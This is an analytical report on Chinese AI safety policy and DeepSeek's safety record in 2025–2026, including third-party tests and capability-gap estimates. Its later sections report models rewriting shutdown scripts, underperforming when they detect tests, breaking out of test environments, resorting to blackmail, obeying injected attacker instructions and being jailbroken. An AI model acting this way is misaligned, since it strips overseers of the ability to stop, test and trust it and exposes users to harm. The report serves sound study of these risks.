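The Chinese policy documents of 2025 and 2026 show no loss of interest in the danger of losing control of AI. Officials and their advisers described it in more detail after R1 than before, and by 2026 Xi was calling for AI to stay under human control. But officials gave AI companies few binding duties to keep it there. R1's success could have pushed policy in either direction. Leaders who suddenly saw a chance of catching up with the United States might have lost interest in anything that could slow them down, or a more confident Beijing might have felt freer to regulate, as Sheehan thought it had before ChatGPT.

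DeepSeek cannot explain all of this, because some of the work began in 2024. An official committee named loss of control as a risk that September, and the people behind CnAISDA were preparing it months before R1 came out.

### The launch of CnAISDA

Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research institutes under the industry ministry.

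Several of the people involved had warned about loss of control for years. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI was like a new species far more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* about the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

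The document they presented in Paris has six proposals. One is for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and, in the English version, to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In the Chinese version, the proposal is for warnings about such systems, with no mention of thresholds. Even so, this was more than France or India had done. Both had announced similar institutes the month before without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

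Work toward CnAISDA began before R1's release in January 2025, so the institute was not a response to it. Chinese experts spoke in favour of a national institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become it. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to CnAISDA's current Chinese name.

DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in how Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the launch. In an article in the *South China Morning Post*, she argued that open-source models like China's were safer than closed Western ones because outsiders could find their faults. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had warned that releasing very capable models could be catastrophic. Fu admitted that open models might be easier to misuse. Her argument does not address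 how to remove a fault from copies the developer no longer controls.

CnAISDA is also weak. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Fu said the government supported it but did not say which part. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions, though they thought the experts were sincere.

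### Scholars on DeepSeek and risk

Some Chinese scholars were uneasy even as the country celebrated DeepSeek. On 21 February 2025, nine of them discussed the company at a seminar on "China's moment" in AI, and a journal published their contributions in March. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies foreign Marxism, expressed the most unease in *Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era* (2025). He praised R1 at length for its low cost, openness and visible reasoning, then argued that DeepSeek had moved AI from an age of empire, under American dominance, to an age of warring states. He regretted that the Paris summit had pushed safety aside in favour of competition.

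Wang's reasoning about control drew on Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher. People do not fully understand how AI's intelligence arises, he wrote, so they cannot be sure that a future system will not rewrite its instructions. A system that surpassed people in every way might not accept their control. He compared AI to a tiger cub whose owners must make sure it cannot kill them when it grows up. He added that politics made the problem harder, because if people cannot agree on what AI is for, nobody can guarantee that it will keep to human values, even if engineers learn how to make it do so. He wanted China to improve the uses of AI instead of single-mindedly pursuing AGI.

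This was unusual among the speakers. According to the journal's summary, Chen Xiaoping also wanted AI to stay controllable, but most of the others discussed subjects such as education, prices and social change. Cai Hengjin hoped that research on consciousness would help bring about superintelligence.

Concern also appeared closer to the Party. In *From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance*, Weng Chunlu (2025) proposed designing AI policy to prevent a "Chernobyl accident", with safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backup systems. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, submitted the article in April 2025. It suggests that national pride had not made the subject taboo, though a student's article does not show what leaders think.

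### Xi's "unprecedented" risks

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 or so leaders, held its first study session on AI since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, an expert in computer vision, gave a lecture, and then Xi spoke. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules. He also wanted systems for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", in the official English of China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

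The April session is the step that DeepSeek most plausibly brought about. ChinaTalk noted that one past lecturer had needed more than three months to prepare, so officials may have begun planning the session in January. It also thought Xi's call for early warning echoed the Paris document, and took this as a sign that top leaders were listening to experts such as Yao and Xue.

Specialists disagreed about how much was new. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the session, Scott Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual. But the Politburo had already asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2018, and China's emergency plan, revised in February 2025, contained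 similar mechanisms. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed, since the summary mentions neither language models nor AGI.

Xi named no particular risk, so he may have meant unemployment or political content as much as loss of control. The word "controllable" does not show that he meant loss of control, because elsewhere in the same summary he calls for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, which means technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

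The summary also doesn't portray China's leaders as believing they had caught up. Xi told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on", and five of the six paragraphs on his speech cover subjects other than risk, such as chips, industry, talent and foreign cooperation. R1 may have made China's leaders more hopeful, but they still wanted to catch up while managing the risks.

### The global plan of July 2025

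Singer and colleagues had suggested judging CnAISDA's influence by whether top leaders engaged seriously with the risks of the most advanced AI, and made concrete commitments, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. On 26 July, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference. One of its 13 points is about safety. It calls for risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response, but does not single out loss of control. Most of the others deal with matters such as infrastructure, data, energy use and help for developing countries.

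The result was weak by that test. The plan kept safety on China's diplomatic agenda but did not commit China to anything specific about its own most capable models.

Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad. That would move the work from a small group of worried experts to a body with much broader aims.

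### Three versions of the safety framework

The best evidence of change comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee has rewritten every September since 2024, producing one version before R1 and two after it. The committee, TC260, writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

All three versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* include loss of control. *Version 1.0* (2024) lists the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", in which a system acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. Thorbecke (2026), in the December 2026 Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, mistakenly wrote that the third version "explicitly adds" loss of control.

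| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in the document** | Last of the "ethical" risks | Also a guiding principle and the first item in a new appendix | Also in the preface and among the existing flaws of models |
| **What might happen** | AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI improves itself beyond what people can foresee or control |
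| **Evidence given** | None | None | Reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities or broke into real systems |
| **Response** | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | "Circuit breakers" and final decisions by people | A separate scheme for managing AI agents, and work on shared rules for catastrophic risks |

The committee's 2024 document has only one sentence on the danger of loss of control. A table at the end matches each risk with technical remedies, and the only remedy it lists for loss of control is emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors. An emergency switch at a power station, for example, would do little to stop a system that had copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

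TC260 published the second version on 15 September 2025, eight months after R1, and added "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the committee's preface described AI as having advanced "beyond expectation", citing powerful reasoning models and the open release of efficient small ones. Both descriptions fit DeepSeek's January 2025 releases, so the kind of progress China had celebrated that spring was now a reason to revise its list of dangers.

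Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that faults in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer were not satisfied with its proposed remedy, which was to better assess how faults spread. Still, this went further than the first version, in which TC260 had given the same warning about base models but recommended open-source release without connecting it to that risk.

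TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger as already present. It describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test and into a real outside system to improve their scores. It names no company, but the last description matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

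These reports weaken the case for the circuit breaker proposed the year before, which works only if the system cannot disable it. The committee wrote that such behaviour creates new difficulties in interrupting AI and testing it reliably. It also acknowledged that nobody can repair every copy of an open model at once, which applies to R1.

The third version also offers some evidence of what Xi meant in 2025. Under the principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 repeats his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and adds that AI must always remain under human control. By 2026, the committee was therefore applying his instructions to loss of control, though this does not prove that Xi had it in mind in 2025.

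Counting how often such documents use the phrase "loss of control" would exaggerate the concern. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that Fu Ying leads, found no established Chinese definition of the phrase for AI. In ordinary Chinese, *shikong* can mean either that a machine fails to work as intended or that people can no longer direct it. The first framework uses the phrase for breakdowns caused by misuse or outside attacks, and the second uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons. The passages in the table are about AI that people can no longer direct.

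### Guidance, standards and a planned law

None of the framework's three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said on state television that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies (transcript reposted by Huaqiao Net as *News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!*, 2026). He also thought following it would win companies their users' trust.

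Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards it needed. Ten days after publishing the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. This is one reason they think the framework is meant mainly for people inside China, not just as a display for foreigners. Another is that TC260 published it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later.

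But the standards that China had finished by then included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. Sheehan and Singer wrote that China's binding AI rules have focused mainly on political content, and judged that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. In September 2025, Geopolitechs saw little appetite for new binding law and thought the lively academic debate had limited influence on policy.

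The State Council's handling of the proposed AI law supports this view. It listed a general law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 plan, which included only legislation for AI's "healthy development". This is the best evidence that Beijing became less willing to regulate after DeepSeek. However, a general law would have covered much more than loss of control, and Xi had asked for faster lawmaking only weeks before the 2025 plan.

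The government became more active in 2026. In May, regulators issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. By early December, officials had announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, Thorbecke reported.

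A law of that kind could cover how companies train and internally test models, which rules on chatbots' answers barely affect. Officials have not announced the details that will determine whether it helps with loss of control, such as whether a company must prove that it can shut a model down and who would check.

### "American fearmongering"

Chinese officials often dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering, as the foreign ministry did when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Yet two days after his essay, TC260 published the third framework, whose preface raises the first of his two reasons for acting now, that AI has begun to improve itself and may advance beyond human control. The committee must have written most of the framework before the essay appeared. Officials were rejecting an American plan that would also have restricted China's chips, so their anger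 is poor evidence that they think the danger is invented.

Chinese officials tended to see danger first in the other country's models, as American politicians had done with DeepSeek. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could threaten China's critical infrastructure. But The Straits Times also noted that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had got out of a British test environment in August.

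Xi has become clearer about human control of AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", and China's summary of his meeting with Trump at the November summit in Shenzhen contains almost the same words. The science ministry had already used the phrase in ethical guidelines in 2021, but now the country's leader uses it too.

Thorbecke thinks the Party has a selfish reason to be sincere about preventing loss of control, because AI that nobody can control would threaten its power. Sheehan and Singer made a similar point about the second framework. This motive does not depend on goodwill towards other countries, and DeepSeek's success did not remove it. It may be stronger when the most capable models used in China are Chinese, since an accident is then more likely to start there. The same motive explains why censorship came first, and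 it gives Beijing no obvious reason to let foreigners inspect its models.

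## DeepSeek's own record on safety testing

Because Beijing placed few binding duties on AI developers, DeepSeek largely decided for itself how to test its models and what to publish. A month before R1 came out, it promised to look for severe risks, but it released R1 without any safety results. By November 2026 it was paying outsiders to check whether its flagship model, V4 Pro, could escape human control. In between, Americans who examined DeepSeek's models mostly looked for other dangers.

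### The promises of December 2024

DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments. The companies promised to look for severe threats in their models by attacking them (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures to keep them secure.

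Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this text with the commitments that 16 mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of advanced models to sign the Seoul commitments. Singer thought they had directly inspired the Chinese text, because the two are so similar, sometimes word for word.

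The two sets of commitments differ most on when a company should stop. The Seoul signatories agreed to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The Chinese companies promised more on protecting data and infrastructure and on making open-source releases safe, but their text is much weaker on red lines. Singer suggested that the government did not want to appear to be over-regulating AI. The weaker red lines are a serious omission for loss of control, because a company can keep a promise to test a model and then release it whatever the tests find.

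Both sets of promises were voluntary. Singer gave the Chinese promises somewhat more weight because the ministry backed the industry alliance behind them, and the alliance's earlier pledges had led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Early tests of R1

When DeepSeek released R1 the following month, it published many test scores for mathematics and coding, but none for safety. Others soon published safety results. Researchers from Cisco, an American networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania chose 50 harmful requests at random from a standard set and sent them to R1, using an automated method to try to get round its safeguards. The security firm Qualys ran a larger test on a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Researchers at Mondragon and Seville universities in Spain tested a bigger distilled model, mostly with unsafe requests that were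 not designed to defeat its safeguards.

| Testers | Model | Requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Pennsylvania | R1 | 50 | 100% |
| Qualys | Small model distilled from R1 | 885 | 58% |
| Mondragon and Seville | Larger model distilled from R1 | 1,260 | 12% |

Cisco's 100% figure became the best known. Its sample of 50 requests was small but enough to show that the safeguards were very weak. A model that refused even 6% of such requests would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing none of the 50.

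In Cisco's tests, R1 was far less safe than the American reasoning model it imitated, but about as safe as the leading American open-weight model. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time, compared with 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Spanish researchers also found R1 much less safe than OpenAI's newest reasoning model, o3-mini, which answered 1.2% of their requests unsafely.

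All these tests were about misuse, not loss of control. Amodei also raised a misuse concern in February 2025, when he said DeepSeek had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests on bioweapons information. He gave no figures, and said he did not think such models were truly dangerous yet.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature*

DeepSeek published its first substantial safety results in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the January version, the company had said little about safety. It briefly described training R1 to avoid harmful answers, and admitted that this made the model refuse some questions in a Chinese general-knowledge test. After comments from reviewers, the company added a long safety report as a supplement.

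DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. This was a modest claim, given how badly GPT-4o had done in Cisco's test. DeepSeek also warned that attackers could get R1 to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability could make those plans more practical.

DeepSeek wrote that R1 was much safer when combined with the filtering system on the company's own service. But people who download the weights do not get that filter, and DeepSeek acknowledged that they could also weaken the model's built-in protections by retraining it. Retraining is very common. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of the new modified models that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

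The published tests covered harms such as discrimination and crime, not loss of control. DeepSeek may have done more in private. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month, citing one unnamed person, that the company had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, suggested that a Chinese company might keep such work quiet because it may find it harder to win over regulators and investors if it publicises its model's risks. A lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that a company did no testing, though it leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

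### CAISI's findings and the American complaint

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. Besides comparing their capabilities with those of American models, it reported on security and censorship:

- **Hijacking.** In simulations, AI agents built on R1-0528, an updated R1 that CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords.
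- **Harmful requests.** R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Censorship.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The second result suggests that American companies had greatly improved their safeguards since January while DeepSeek had not, although Cisco and CAISI ran different tests on different models. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

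Hijacking comes closest to loss of control because the agent stops obeying its user, but it is a security failure, since the agent obeys another person instead. CAISI did not report whether the models would resist shutdown or copy themselves. That omission fits the instructions Lutnick had given CAISI that June, which did not mention loss of control.

American criticism of DeepSeek was therefore almost entirely about data, censorship and misuse. The main exception came from Anthropic, which in June 2025 repeated its blackmail experiment on models from several companies. R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 96%. When Clark told the House committee a few days later that every major company's models behaved like this, members did not use the result to criticize DeepSeek. It would have been weak grounds for criticism, since the American model had resorted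 to blackmail more often.

Like DeepSeek, some American companies had a thin public record on safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, placed DeepSeek well behind the top three companies, alongside two other Chinese companies and two American ones, Meta and xAI. All five had major gaps in their risk disclosures and their plans for managing risk.

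### Chinese tests for loss of control

Chinese organisations tested DeepSeek's models for loss of control more directly than the American government did. According to a 2025 DIGITIMES report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight, and singled out updated versions of V3 and R1.

In July 2025, CAICT, which had announced the 2024 commitments, graded the risks of 15 Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek. It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT withheld the names from most of its detailed results, which made it hard for the public to hold any one company to its promises.

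In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with roots at Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests of whether DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, acting as an agent, would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions but often disabled the software meant to shut it down. In another test, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, though the testers had told it not to interfere.

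DeepSeek itself commissioned the next assessment from Concordia AI, which tested the August 2026 version of V4 Pro for cyberattack, biological, chemical, harmful manipulation and loss-of-control risks. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek gave up any right to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period. Its dangerous abilities in all five areas were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models, but it too sometimes rewrote the script that was supposed to shut it down.

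| Testers | Model | Condition | Interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash | Warned that shutdown was near | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro | No added guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro | With guardrails | 12% |

The Fangcun researchers attributed the behavior to the model's drive to finish its task, which explains why a plain instruction to allow shutdown helped so much. An operator can easily add that instruction, but someone running a downloaded copy may not think of it. A 2% rate is still high for an agent that people use millions of times. For now the models' limited abilities provide some protection, since an operator can stop a system that edits a script but cannot copy itself elsewhere. That protection will shrink if the models become more capable and remain just as inclined to keep working.

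These percentages are less reliable than they look, because both groups found that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. Concordia found this especially often in its shutdown and blackmail-type scenarios. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, had already described a case in which V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown as unreal and ignore it.

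Concordia was more worried about deliberate attacks. When its testers tried to get around V4 Pro's safeguards, adjusting their methods as they went, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reported that the American research group FAR.AI had also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle. Concordia had access to V4 Pro only through an online interface, so it could not test what happens when someone retrains the weights. Other open-weight developers rarely report such tests either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found them in the documentation of only one of the language models it reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

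Fu Ying had defended open models on the grounds that outsiders could find their faults. Outsiders such as Fangcun and Concordia did find faults in DeepSeek's models, but these two needed only the kind of online access that companies with closed models also sell.

### How unusual the V4 Pro assessment was

DeepSeek's decision to pay for a public assessment stands out against the record of Chinese companies as a whole. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine of them had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

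| What the company published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases evidently had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. Thorbecke wrote that safety reports "accompanied" 3.6% of the releases, but the firm counted only 1.1% with results at launch.

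SemiAnalysis counted no American models, so its figure cannot show how far Chinese companies lag behind American ones. It also gives every release equal weight, though the 857 models can hardly all be flagships, since nine companies released them in under six years. Counting companies instead of models gives a much more favorable result. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI providers, a group that includes Google, Meta and xAI, publish some numerical safety results. But a company needs only one good report to be counted among the seven, however many models it releases without one.

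The V4 Pro assessment would not have added that model to the nine releases with results at launch, because Concordia published it in late November, more than three months after the date in the tested version's name. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in the meantime. Frequent updates make this a recurring problem. *Silent Updates* notes that the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models over 19 months, so a customer who read a safety report on one of them might soon be using another.

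Tencent did better on timing. When it announced its open-weight model Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it promised to publish within days both the weights and a system card, a document on how a model works and what risks it poses (Tencent, 2026). The card is 81 pages long. Two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested Hy4 before its release, and Thorbecke considered Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of the most serious risks in such a document. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026).

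Other Chinese companies took similar steps that autumn. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest Kimi model, and Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Most of these measures target misuse, though a model that is worse at hacking should also be less able to break out of a test. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its newest flagship closed, so it can still correct or withdraw that model.

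## How far DeepSeek narrowed the capability gap

Warnings that an American slowdown would let China win depend on how small the capability gap is. In early 2025 some analysts took R1 as evidence that China had almost caught up and that export controls had failed. Others replied that R1 only matched what OpenAI had shown months earlier, at about the cost expected from ordinary progress. Most estimates since then put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind, depending on the tests and the date.

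### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute on global conflict, came closest to declaring parity. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (2025), he said that American companies had thought they were two years ahead of China, but that the lead now looked more like three to six months. He added that the two countries might even be level in algorithms. Yasir Atalan, of the Washington think tank CSIS, wrote in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 had appeared "contrary to what export controls promised". At about the same time, three other Chinese labs had announced models that they said could match o1.

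Yet neither would call R1 a Sputnik moment. Goodrich thought it was too early to say, and Atalan said "not yet". Both also expected a chip shortage to hold China back later. Goodrich suspected it already had, since DeepSeek stopped accepting new users after R1's release, probably because it could not serve them all.

Huw Roberts rejected the comparison more firmly in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He argued that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply the rest with far more computing power. He thought China might produce a real Sputnik moment by putting AI to use across its economy faster than the United States, or by succeeding with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies spent everything on larger language models.

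Tim Fist gave Congress the most detailed case against comparing DeepSeek's releases to Sputnik. In his testimony for the April hearing on DeepSeek (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025), he called the comparison "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". Sputnik was a dramatic leap, but DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the best American ones. The Soviet Union also built Sputnik with its own technology, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and research.

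Like Amodei, Fist thought V3's training cost was close to the usual trend, but his own figures suggest otherwise. He estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, as both men assumed, eight months should make a model cheaper by a factor of

$$4^{8/12} \approx 2.5$$

V3 therefore cost about a quarter of what the trend predicted. The tenfold figure is uncertain because it depends on outside estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek was behind in ability but unusually good at saving money.

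The Sputnik comparison fits Washington's reaction better than it fits the technology. Fist acknowledged that R1 had surprised Washington, even though DeepSeek had published its research. He wanted a government team to evaluate foreign models before they made headlines, and suggested that the AI Safety Institute could house it. He also proposed an interpretability project on the scale of the Human Genome Project, mainly to make American models more reliable and to detect back doors.

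### Counting the gap in months

Analysts can measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached a given model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He found that R1 was 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of its first o1 models on 12 September 2024.

Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of tests, gives R1 a score of 139.3. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models are 136.6 for o1-mini, from September 2024, and 142.7 for the full o1, which it dates to 17 December. R1 falls between the two, so an analyst has to choose where to start counting. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three choices, which give these results for R1:

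| Count from | Date | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| The last American record that R1 beat (o1-mini) | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months |
| The first American model that beat R1 (o1) | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| A trend line through o1, rising 14 points a year | 21 September 2024 | 4.0 months |

R1 was better than o1-mini but worse than o1, so counting the lag from o1-mini overstates it and counting from o1 understates it. The blogger prefers a trend line, which avoids both problems but assumes that progress is smooth.

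Raschka counted from the first American model to match R1, as in the second row, but got 130 days, while Epoch's scores give 34 days. The difference is entirely due to the two indexes using different tests. Epoch's margins of error for R1 and o1-mini overlap, so R1 may not have been better than o1-mini.

### Comparing test scores

An analyst can instead give two models the same tests. CAISI (2026) did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out that month. Some of the results were:

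| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

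The nearly equal scores in the first three rows can hide a gap between the models. Scores near 100% leave little room for a better model to score higher, and developers can tune their models to well-known public tests.

CAISI combined its results with a method that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ depends on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

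$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On CAISI's published scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 13 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind because its overall result was close to that of GPT-5, from August 2025. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, which suggests that the disagreement was about which tests to use, not whether DeepSeek's results were honest. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. But CAISI also aims to protect American leadership, and weighting five subject areas equally is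 only one reasonable choice. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index.

Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. That same month, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score but corresponds to a lag of four months.

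### From DeepSeek to Kimi

DeepSeek fell further behind in the year after R1. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. One American model did similar work for 35% less than V3.1. (DeepSeek later regained its price advantage, and V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.) On Epoch AI's index, R1 had trailed o1 by about 3 points, but in December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 9 points. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around the time of R1.

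By then, other Chinese companies had overtaken DeepSeek. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, to be the most capable Chinese model so far.

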